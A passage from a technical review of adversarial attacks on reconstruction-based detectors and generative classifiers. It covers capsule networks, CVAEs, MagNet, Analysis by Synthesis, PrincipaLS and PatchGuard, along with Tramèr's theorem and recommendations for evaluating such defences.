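The capsule network did best in every row, but only partly because of its detector. In the targeted MNIST test, the attack fooled the capsule classifier 50.7% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the conditional CNN and 95.5% for the unconditional one. The detectors differed much less, missing 66%, 69% and 75%, respectively, of the attacks that fooled the classifier. In the untargeted MNIST test, the capsule detector was clearly better, missing 43% of the successful attacks, compared with 88% and 74% for the CNNs. On SVHN, it missed 97% of the successful targeted attacks.

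Qin and colleagues conclude that conditioning on the class makes a model more robust. In their targeted tests, the conditional CNN did slightly better than the unconditional one. Among the versions of a capsule network they compared on CIFAR-10, the one whose decoder received every class's features had the highest undetected rate at a given false positive rate. But in the untargeted MNIST test the conditional CNN did worse, with an undetected rate of 87.7% against 70.5% for the unconditional one. An untargeted attacker may benefit from conditioning, because each wrong label produces a different reconstruction and the attacker can use whichever is closest to the image.

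Qin and colleagues tested attacks by someone without access to the target network. They built detector-aware attacks on a substitute network and tried them on the real one. On MNIST, the undetected rate for targeted attacks was 11.0% for the conditional CNN, 4.8% for the unconditional CNN and 1.0% for the capsule network. For untargeted attacks, the rates were 24.9%, 8.9% and 2.4%. The conditional CNN's classifier was also easier to fool in these tests, which explains some of the gap between the two CNNs.

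A stronger attack removed some of the capsule network's advantage. In a capsule network, small groups of units each vote for every class, and a repeated weighting step called routing combines the votes. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, suspected that routing hides the gradients an attacker needs, and attacked the votes directly. The undetected rates for untargeted, detector-aware attacks rose on all three datasets:

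| Dataset | Attack on the final output | Attack on the votes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 57.8% | 67.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.2% | 86.1% |
| SVHN | 94.7% | 96.8% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the conditional CNN had a rate of 81.2% in the same study. The capsule network therefore did better than the conditional CNN against the older attack but worse against the new one. The older attack also worked better in this study than in the 2019 study (57.8% versus 37.9% on MNIST), so comparisons are safer within each study than between them. Gu and colleagues expect stronger attacks to follow and decline to call capsule networks more robust than CNNs.

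### Attacks that come to resemble the target class

Qin and colleagues displayed randomly chosen images from undetected attacks on SVHN in which the target was the digit 0. Many of those that fooled the capsule network had come to look like zeros. Qin and colleagues argue that if people would also read the altered image as a 0, the classifier's answer is reasonable and the detector is right not to flag it. Attacks on the capsule network also succeeded much more often between classes that look alike, while success against the CNNs depended far less on similarity. Frosst and colleagues had seen something similar on Fashion-MNIST, where images altered to pass as trousers resembled trousers only when the attack was on the capsule network, and no shoe could pass as trousers.

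The two-line model partly supports the reasoning. An attacker can lower the error under label B only by moving the input towards B's line, which makes it resemble B more. But after moving 0.30, the point that started at $(0.5, 0)$ passes as B at about $(0.196, 0)$, where it is still nearly seven times as likely to come from A. A threshold set to accept 95% of normal inputs has to accept some that fit another class better.

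The 2019 paper also doesn't report how many successful attacks had changed their appearance, so they can't be subtracted from the 33.7% or the 79.2%. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Qin, Frosst and colleagues asked people to label adversarial images. The undetected attacks often resembled the target class, which is evidence for the reply. However, those attacks were on a stronger capsule-based defence with three detection mechanisms, and people would still classify some of the undetected images correctly when the network would not.

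Gu and colleagues also found that some house numbers visibly turned into the target digit, while others, particularly large digits and ones with thin strokes, did not. The images from the stronger attack looked much like those from the weaker one, so the stronger attack's higher undetected rates probably don't come from changing the digits more visibly.

The argument is also weak for the other models. According to Qin and colleagues, attacked images rarely come to resemble the target class when the model is a standard CNN, and the CNNs had the higher undetected rates in 2019. Class-conditional reconstruction alone evidently doesn't make attacked images resemble the target class. Even a real change of class can be harmful. If a forger turns a 1 into a 7 on a cheque, every reader will see a 7, but the amount is still wrong.

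### The test on a CVAE

Of these groups, only Kalaria and colleagues attacked a CVAE detector directly. Their attacker had full access to both the ResNet-18 classifier and the CVAE, and combined the two aims in a weighted sum like the one above. They reported the results as curves, without a table of numbers, but the curves show a clear trade-off. As the weight on the reconstruction error grew, the detector's AUC fell, and so did the share of images that fooled the classifier. On CIFAR-10, a high weight defeated the detector, but the attack then fooled the classifier on only a few images.

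Allowing larger perturbations made the attack more successful against the classifier and, on average, harder to detect. Kalaria and colleagues conclude that fooling both networks on many images takes a much larger, visible perturbation. This is a weaker claim than the one about capsule networks, because a visible perturbation may look like noise rather than make a cat look like a dog. Visibility also doesn't help a system that runs without human supervision.

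The test also omits several easier options for an attacker. Kalaria and colleagues tried only targeted attacks, with a randomly chosen wrong class for each image. They explain that the CVAE's label is the classifier's predicted class, which changes in jumps, so the error is differentiable only if the label stays fixed. But with ten classes, an attacker can still carry out an untargeted attack by targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn and keeping the best result. Qin and colleagues also succeeded with an untargeted attack that lowered the error for whatever label the classifier currently gave.

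Choosing the target class at random can make the attack look much harder than it is. Turning a cat into a dog probably takes a smaller change than turning it into a lorry, just as $(0.5, 0)$ needs a smaller change than $(1.5, 0)$ to pass as B. An attacker who only needs any wrong answer would choose the easy target.

The largest gap is that the paper doesn't report the undetected rate. It plots the classifier's error rate separately from the detector's ROC curves, so a reader can't tell how many attempts both fooled the classifier and evaded the detector. In the made-up example above, the detection rate was high at the low weight and the attack's success rate was low at the high weight, but 35% of attempts achieved both aims at the medium weight. The paper's curves are consistent with a good detector, but also with one that is weak at intermediate weights. Kalaria and colleagues also didn't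 attack an unconditional version of their network, which would have shown whether the label makes evasion harder.

### MagNet

MagNet, which uses ordinary autoencoders and no class label, is the clearest case of a reconstruction-based defence failing under attack. Its performance fell sharply when the attacker had full knowledge of it, and every adversarial example built with knowledge of its repairing autoencoder evaded the defence. In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) claimed protection only against an attacker who knows the classifier but not the autoencoders. To keep the autoencoders unpredictable, they trained several and picked one at random at run time. In their tests, this raised the classifier's accuracy on Carlini–Wagner examples from 0% to 80%.

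In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated the system under those same conditions. They had no access to the defender's autoencoders, so they trained their own and designed images to fool those. Their objective had separate terms for fooling the classifier, evading the detectors and keeping the perturbation small. The images fooled the defender's system 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class.

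MagNet did make the attacker change the images more. On MNIST, the mean L2 distortion rose from 1.64 without the defence to 2.25 with it, an increase of 37%. On CIFAR-10 it rose by 50%, from 0.30 to 0.45, but the perturbations were still very small.

The result also shows that testing a detector on attacks that ignore it can reveal little about how well it detects attacks designed to evade it. In the later comparison by Kalaria and colleagues, MagNet's detector was almost as good as the CVAE at detecting ordinary Carlini–Wagner attacks on MNIST. But an attack from the same family, with a term added to evade the detector, defeats MagNet almost every time.

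A CVAE may not fail as badly as MagNet. MagNet's reconstruction does not depend on the classifier's answer, so the attacker only has to avoid adding detail that the autoencoders can't rebuild. With a CVAE, the attacker needs the whole image to be easy to rebuild under the wrong label, which should be harder if the decoder really uses the label. MagNet's threshold was also lenient, flagging only 0.1% of normal images, compared with 5% in the capsule tests. However, hiding the detector's weights did not protect MagNet, and there is no obvious reason why it would protect a CVAE.

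### Steering the encoder

So far, the attacker has lowered the error by making the image more like something the decoder can produce. The encoder offers another way, because it chooses the code that the decoder receives. For an input $x$ with label $y$, encoder $g$ and decoder $h$,

$$\|x - h(g(x,y),y)\|^2 \;\ge\; \min_z \|x - h(z,y)\|^2$$

The left side is the error that the detector measures, and the right side is the error with the best possible code. In the ideal two-line model the two are almost equal, so steering the encoder gains almost nothing. The gap may be larger in a trained network, because an encoder that never received a cat with the label "dog" was not trained to find the dog code that best matches a given cat. If a much better code exists, a small perturbation might push the encoder towards it and lower the error while hardly changing the picture.

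None of these studies measured that gap for a CVAE, but two groups have shown that attackers can manipulate a VAE's encoder. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (Tabacof, Tavares and Valle, 2016) describes attempts to alter an image slightly so that the VAE would reconstruct a completely different one. Optimizing the alteration to produce the target output directly only blurred the reconstruction. Giving the altered image nearly the same latent code as the target image worked better.

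The attack was still much harder than fooling a classifier. Perturbations of the size that fools a classifier barely changed the reconstruction, and each gain in similarity to the target required a roughly proportional increase in distortion. VAEs were slightly more resistant than plain autoencoders, and both were much more resistant on MNIST than on SVHN.

Tabacof and colleagues found nearly the same proportional relationship in the raw outputs of classifiers, before conversion to probabilities. A classifier seems more fragile partly because a modest change in those outputs can switch its answer, whereas a reconstruction changes gradually. This comparison is less reassuring for a detector than for an autoencoder, because a detector adds a threshold. An attacker doesn't need a perfect reconstruction, only an error just below the threshold.

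*Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) compared three attacks on VAEs and VAE-GANs. The first targeted a classifier trained on the latent codes, the second targeted the model's output, and the third targeted the latent code itself. On MNIST, the output and latent-code attacks worked about equally well. On SVHN, the latent-code attack made the VAE-GAN reconstruct about 85 of 100 house numbers as convincing zeros, compared with about five for the output attack. Random noise of the same size had no significant effect on the MNIST reconstructions, so the attacks' effect depended on the direction of the perturbation as well as its size.

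Neither study shows an attack that evades a detector. Both groups tried to produce a wrong reconstruction, and a detector would flag a 7 reconstructed as a 0 because the error is large. The models also had no class label. The results show only that an attacker can manipulate the latent code. An attacker who knows about the detector can therefore target the encoder as well as make the image look more like the wrong class. Kalaria's CVAE might be particularly vulnerable, because each of its encoders was trained on a single class but has to process images from other classes whenever the classifier makes a mistake.

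Attackers can push reconstruction error up as well as down. Raising it can fool detectors that treat a low error as the sign of an AI-generated image. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, 2026) and Jiang, Yi and colleagues (*Fragile Reconstruction*, 2026) found that barely visible perturbations can defeat such detectors.

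## Attempts to make evasion harder

An attacker who can steer the encoder may be able to lower the reconstruction error without making the image look much more like the wrong class. The most direct remedy is to stop using the encoder once training is over. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, did this in a classifier called Analysis by Synthesis. It has one VAE per class, and each code has eight numbers. To classify an image, the program does the following for every class:

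1. It tries 8,000 random codes and keeps the one with the highest score.
2. It improves that code with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. It records the final score as the score of the class.

The image then gets the label of the class with the highest score. The score combines the squared reconstruction error with the part of the KL term that depends on the code:

$$\ell_c(x) = \text{constant} - \min_z\left[\frac{\|x - G_c(z)\|^2}{2s^2} + \frac{\|z\|^2}{2}\right]$$

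Here $G_c$ is the decoder for class $c$ and $s^2$ is the assumed noise variance.

### Why the score changes only gradually

Suppose an image $x$ belongs to class $y$, its best code under that class is $z^*$, and the distance between the image and its reconstruction is $r$. An attacker adds a perturbation of L2 length $\varepsilon$.

The true class can't lose much. The code $z^*$ is still available, and it still decodes to the same reconstruction, which is now at most $r + \varepsilon$ away from the altered image. Leaving out the constant, the score of class $y$ is therefore at least

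$$-\frac{(r+\varepsilon)^2}{2s^2} - \frac{\|z^*\|^2}{2}$$

The attack can't raise the score of a wrong class $c$ much either. Let $d_c$ be the distance from $x$ to the closest image that the decoder for $c$ can produce. The attacked image is still at least $d_c - \varepsilon$ from anything that decoder can produce, so if $\varepsilon < d_c$, the score of class $c$ is at most $-(d_c - \varepsilon)^2/(2s^2)$.

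The classifier is still right while the lower limit for $y$ is above the upper limit for every other class. Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the guaranteed radius:

$$\varepsilon < \min_{c \neq y} \frac{d_c^2 - r^2 - s^2\|z^*\|^2}{2(d_c + r)}$$

If the last term in the numerator is negligible, this is $(d_c - r)/2$, half the difference between the two distances. The argument fails for a trained encoder because a small change in the image could move the code far and ruin the reconstruction under the true label.

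In the two-line model, the guaranteed radius for $(1.5, 0)$ is 0.74, but an attacker has to move the point 1.06. The guaranteed radius is smaller because it is calculated as if one perturbation could move the point straight away from A's line and straight towards B's line at the same time, although those two directions are at right angles here.

A CVAE detector that searched for the best code for each input, instead of using the encoder's, could offer a similar guarantee. Moving an image by $\varepsilon$ changes its distance $d_t$ to the nearest possible reconstruction under label $t$ by at most $\varepsilon$. With a threshold $\tau$ on the squared error, an attacker therefore has to move the image at least $d_t - \sqrt{\tau}$ to pass under that label. For $(1.5, 0)$ under label B, that is 1.30, as before. But the search may also give unaltered anomalies lower errors than the encoder would.

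### How well Analysis by Synthesis worked

Schott and colleagues ran many attacks on each MNIST model and kept the smallest successful perturbation for every image. They compared their classifier with a plain CNN and with a network that had undergone adversarial training, meaning that its training data included adversarial examples:

| | Plain CNN | Adversarially trained network | Analysis by Synthesis | Binary version |
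|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Median L2 distance to an error | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Median L-infinity distance to an error | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy at L-infinity 0.3 | 0% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| Median number of pixels changed | 9 | 4 | 22 | 36 |

The median L2 distance was about twice that of the plain CNN, and many successful attacks produced images that looked halfway between two digits. However, accuracy fell to 8% when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3. On a 28 by 28 image, such a change can have an L2 length of 8.4, so an L2 guarantee gives almost no protection against it. The binary version first rounds every pixel to black or white, which removes most small changes. This suits MNIST, where nearly all pixels are already black or white. The rounding also reduced the median L2 distance to 1.3.

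The guaranteed L2 radius averaged 0.69, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method. The radius is only an estimate, because the calculation assumes the search finds the closest image each wrong class can produce. If the search misses it, $d_c$ comes out too large and so does the radius. *Provably robust deep generative models* (2020) instead trained a VAE with provable bounds on its ELBO under attack.

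Undiscovered attacks may succeed at distances between the guaranteed 0.69 and the observed 2.3. The search also prevents an attacker from computing exact gradients, which Schott and colleagues acknowledge might give their model an unfair advantage. To address this, they used estimated gradients, attacks that need no gradients, and a new attack that repeatedly moves the image 1% of the way towards its reconstruction under the most probable wrong class. The new attack alone had a median distance of 2.7, so it was weaker than all the attacks combined.

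A preliminary version of Analysis by Synthesis classified only 54% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The search also has to run once per class for every image. The method is good evidence that class-conditional reconstruction can resist small L2 attacks on simple images, but offers little evidence that this extends to photographs.

### Correcting the latent code

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, keep the encoder but correct its output with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that sample from a distribution by taking many small random steps. The chain starts at the encoder's code and targets the true posterior, which the encoder only approximates. Each step uses the gradient of $\log p(x \mid z) + \log p(z)$ and random momentum to propose a new code, then accepts or rejects it. After enough steps,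 the decoder or a classifier receives the chain's current code.

The method relies on the attack moving the encoder's code much more than it moves the true posterior. Kuzina and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between the corrected codes of an attacked image and the encoder's codes for the original. The bound is the sum of three terms: a measure of how far the chain is from finishing, the encoder's approximation error on the original image, and a term that disappears as the perturbation shrinks. The theorem holds only in the limit of very small perturbations, so it doesn't give a guaranteed radius like the one above.

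They tested ordinary VAEs with a simple classifier that read the codes. The attacks below could change each pixel by up to 0.1:

| Dataset and measure | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, similarity of attacked and original reconstructions | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| MNIST, accuracy under attack | 8% | 25% |
| MNIST, accuracy without attack | 90% | 76% |
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack | 0% | 14% |
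| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy without attack | 78% | 56% |

The correction repaired reconstructions better than classifications, and it made the classifier noticeably worse on unattacked images. The attackers in these tests did not take the correction into account. In a separate test where they did, Kuzina and colleagues found effective attacks much harder to construct, though the researchers left more sophisticated adaptive methods to future work.

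None of this work tested anomaly detection. The correction should help when an attacker has raised the reconstruction error to make a normal input look anomalous. Demchenko and colleagues used attacks of this kind on detectors of AI-generated images, and the same altered images often fooled several detectors. But an attacker who wants an anomaly to pass needs a latent code from which the decoder can reconstruct it well. Because such a code already fits the image, the correction would probably change it little.

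### PrincipaLS

Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, did test detection. Their method, PrincipaLS, restricts the latent code of an autoencoder that has trained on a single normal class. The encoder outputs a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each one. PrincipaLS then simplifies this grid:

1. It replaces the list at each position with a multiple of one learned direction, which leaves a single number per position.
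2. It approximates the resulting map with a combination of eight learned maps.
3. It reverses both steps to restore the original format, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the result.

Apart from fixed averages, eight numbers now determine everything the decoder receives. An attacker can influence only these numbers, because the directions and maps are set during training. Lo and colleagues combined this with adversarial training, which here uses normal images altered to raise their reconstruction error.

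In the tests, the attacker raised the errors of normal images and lowered those of anomalies. Each class took a turn as the normal one, and the mean AUCs were:

| Dataset | No attack, no defence | PGD, no defence | PGD, adversarial training | PGD, PrincipaLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.964 | 0.051 | 0.357 | 0.706 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.892 | 0.088 | 0.368 | 0.613 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.550 | 0.034 | 0.145 | 0.246 |

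Without a defence, anomalies nearly always had lower errors than normal images after the attack. PrincipaLS restored a useful ranking on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the AUC was still far below 0.5 even with PrincipaLS, though the detector had been close to guessing before the attack. The results were similar for a VAE, whose AUC on MNIST fell from 0.979 to 0.087 under attack and rose to 0.739 with PrincipaLS.

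Lo and colleagues also built two attacks using knowledge of the defence. One tried to make the code look the same before and after the simplification, and the other tried to push the simplified code away from its original value. Neither did better than plain PGD, and both became weaker as the term they added to PGD's objective was given more weight. This is only limited evidence that the defence is robust, because every step of PrincipaLS is differentiable. Plain PGD therefore already attacked the whole system, and the added terms only diverted the optimisation from changing the error.

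### Robust anomaly detection since 2025

PrincipaLS did badly in a later test on larger and more realistic images. Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025), in *PatchGuard*, compared detectors on eight industrial and medical datasets, using an attack with 1,000 steps and a limit of 8/255 per pixel value. The average AUCs were:

| Method | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLASS, a leading method without adversarial training | 0.981 | 0.074 |
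| PrincipaLS | 0.684 | 0.114 |
| PatchGuard | 0.893 | 0.741 |

PatchGuard trains a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, to score each patch as normal or anomalous instead of using reconstruction error. It finds part of the main object in a normal image and distorts a rectangle there, which produces an artificial anomaly in a known place. Training includes attacked versions of both the normal images and the artificial anomalies. An extra loss term makes each patch draw on more of the other patches. On MVTec AD, a collection of images of industrial products with defects, removing that term lowered the AUC under attack from 0.711 to 0.607.

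Nafez and colleagues explain that adversarial training alone achieves little for detectors that train only on normal data, because their training never includes attacked anomalies and so can't teach them to keep those anomalies' scores high. ReContrast, a reconstruction-based method, had an AUC of only 0.051 under attack on MVTec AD even after adversarial training. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) likewise creates artificial anomalies for adversarial training.

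The same explanation applies to a CVAE, which is trained only on images with matching labels. But any training image can be made into an artificial anomaly by giving it a wrong label. C2AE already trains on such pairs, though without applying adversarial attacks to them. Adding attacked pairs would be a natural next step, but it would still leave out anomalies from unknown classes.

PatchGuard's robustness was shown by experiment, so a stronger attack could reduce it. Nafez and colleagues tried several other attacks, and the strongest lowered the AUC on MVTec AD only from 0.711 to 0.692. Other recent work looks for proofs, called certificates, that no attack within a given limit can succeed. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) does this for anomaly detection in time series, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) does it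 for detecting adversarial inputs to existing classifiers.

### How a VAE-based classifier and its detector failed

In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) built several classifiers closely related to the CVAE. Each estimates $\log p(x, y)$ for every label $y$ from ten random codes and chooses the label with the highest value. They also tried three kinds of detector. The first rejects an image whose overall likelihood is low. The second, which is the closest to a CVAE detector, rejects an image if its joint likelihood with the predicted label is unusually low for that class. The third uses a KL divergence to compare the classifier's output probabilities with their average for the predicted class.

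On MNIST, the detectors caught attacks that changed pixels by 0.3 or more. But on a task with only aeroplanes and frogs, both likelihood-based detectors missed attacks with a limit of 0.1, even though the changes were visible and the attacker knew nothing about the detectors. On the full CIFAR-10 task, two of the models that worked directly on pixels classified fewer than half of the clean images correctly. Li and colleagues therefore had the models rebuild an ordinary classifier's features instead of pixels, which raised accuracy to about 90%.

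They also attacked the classifier and detector together. The attack lowered the detection rate but fooled the classifier less often, and they concluded that this attacker could not break both. Kalaria and colleagues later reported the same trade-off for their CVAE.

A better attack removed the trade-off in this case. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined the most robust of these classifiers with its best detector, which used output probabilities. The score for each class had four parts: the reconstruction error, a prediction of the label from the code, and two terms for how likely the code was. Only the label prediction differed much between classes. Attacking that part alone reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the detector flagged only 20% of the attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

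Tramèr and colleagues fooled both the classifier and the detector by altering each CIFAR-10 image until its features matched those of a real image from another class. This worked every time, with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value. On MNIST, each altered image succeeded about 90% of the time. The failures came from the classifier's randomness, since it also misclassified clean images in 5% to 10% of attempts. With the random draws fixed, the attack always succeeded.

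The result does not transfer directly to every CVAE detector. In the attacked model, the decoder rebuilt the image from the code alone, without the label, which may explain why the reconstruction error differed so little between classes. The paper includes no attack on the detector based on the likelihood under the predicted label, and it leaves attacking Analysis by Synthesis as an exercise for readers.

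However, the feature-matching attack is a serious problem for any detector that reconstructs a classifier's features. If the features of an altered cat image match those of a real dog image, a model that receives only those features cannot distinguish them. Class-conditional reconstruction is most competitive at detecting unknown classes when it works on features, so the version that performs best on ordinary anomalies may be especially easy to attack.

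### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much easier it is to detect a suspicious image than to classify it correctly. The proof treats the classifier and detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on an image up to distance $\varepsilon$ if it accepts the original image with the right label and never accepts any image within $\varepsilon$ of it with a wrong label. The robust risk is the share of images on which the system is not robust.

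Any such system can become a classifier that never rejects anything:

1. Run the system on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the system is robust on an image up to $\varepsilon$, and an attacker has moved the image by at most $\varepsilon/2$. The search covers all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered one. These include the original, which the system accepts, so the search will find an accepted image. Every image in the search region is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from the original, so the system can't accept any of them with a wrong label, and whatever the search finds must have the right one.

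A detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$ yields a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$, with no higher risk. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$ by rejecting every input that has a differently classified image within $\varepsilon/2$.

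The theorem does not rule out robust detectors. People seem to classify slightly altered images without trouble, so robust classifiers presumably can exist. The constructed classifier is impractical because searching every nearby image is far too slow. Tramèr argues that such a classifier would still be a surprising achievement, since the obstacle to robust classification seems to be a shortage of data more than of computing power, and the construction needs no extra data.

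The theorem also does not apply to attackers who don't know about the detector, or to ordinary anomalies such as a bus labelled "dog". It requires a true distance between images, so it does not cover adversarial patches, whose size is usually measured by counting adjacent pixels.

Tramèr used the theorem to check the published results of 14 detectors. The results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Li and colleagues' detector was one of the 12. Its CIFAR-10 results implied a classifier with at least 80% accuracy against changes of 13/255, where the best known classifier reached 44%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered all attacks.

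### The risk of the CVAE detector

For papers that don't report the robust risk, Tramèr uses an upper limit:

$$\text{robust risk} \le \text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + \text{clean error}$$

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the share of attacks that the detector misses, and the clean error is the classifier's error rate on unaltered images. For the CIFAR-10 detector of Kalaria and colleagues, FPR and FNR add up to about 0.50 for PGD and 0.70 for FGSM with an L2 limit. Adding the clean error of 0.089 brings the totals to about 0.59 and 0.79.

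If PGD were the worst possible attack, the PGD figure would imply a robust accuracy of at least 41% at 8/255. This result is modest enough to pass Tramèr's check easily. Adversarially trained classifiers had about 79% accuracy at half that distance, which by the converse theorem implies that an inefficient detector can achieve at least 79% at 8/255. The CVAE's attacker also took no account of the detector, so the CVAE's true robust risk could be much higher than 0.59.

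The figure of 0.79 overstates the danger of the L2-limited attack. The sum counts every attack as successful, but this one fooled the classifier on only 34.2% of images. Without a detector, the system would have failed on at most 43% of images, including its mistakes on clean ones. At a threshold with many false alarms, adding the detector could therefore cause more failures than it prevents under this attack.

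### Tests that a credible claim needs

There is no standard attack that settles whether a defence works. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) described how to bypass ten detectors, most of which had faced only weak tests. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, yet Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all 13 that they examined. No single strategy worked on all of them. For a CVAE detector, a convincing evaluation would include at least the following:

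- **A stated limit and full knowledge.** The attacker should know the classifier, encoder, decoder and threshold. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that someone designs after the defence is completely specified. If the defence changes, the attack has to change too.
- **Several attacks on the whole system.** They should target every wrong class, try many weights between the two aims, and include an attempt to match the code or features of a real image from another class. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest objective and adding terms only when it fails.
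- **The undetected rate, counted image by image.** If any of the attacks both fools the classifier and passes the detector, that image counts as a failure. Averaging each attack separately hides cases where different attacks succeed on different images.
- **The cost on normal data.** The false positive rate and the clean error belong beside the undetected rate, at the same threshold.
- **Checks that the attack itself works.** More steps and restarts should eventually stop helping, and very large perturbations should succeed almost always. If random noise or an attack without gradients does better than the gradient-based one, the gradients are probably misleading. A model that draws random codes needs repeated trials on the same image.
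- **Fair comparisons.** An otherwise identical model without labels would show whether conditioning helps. An adversarially trained classifier, tested at half the distance, would show whether the claimed robustness is plausible.
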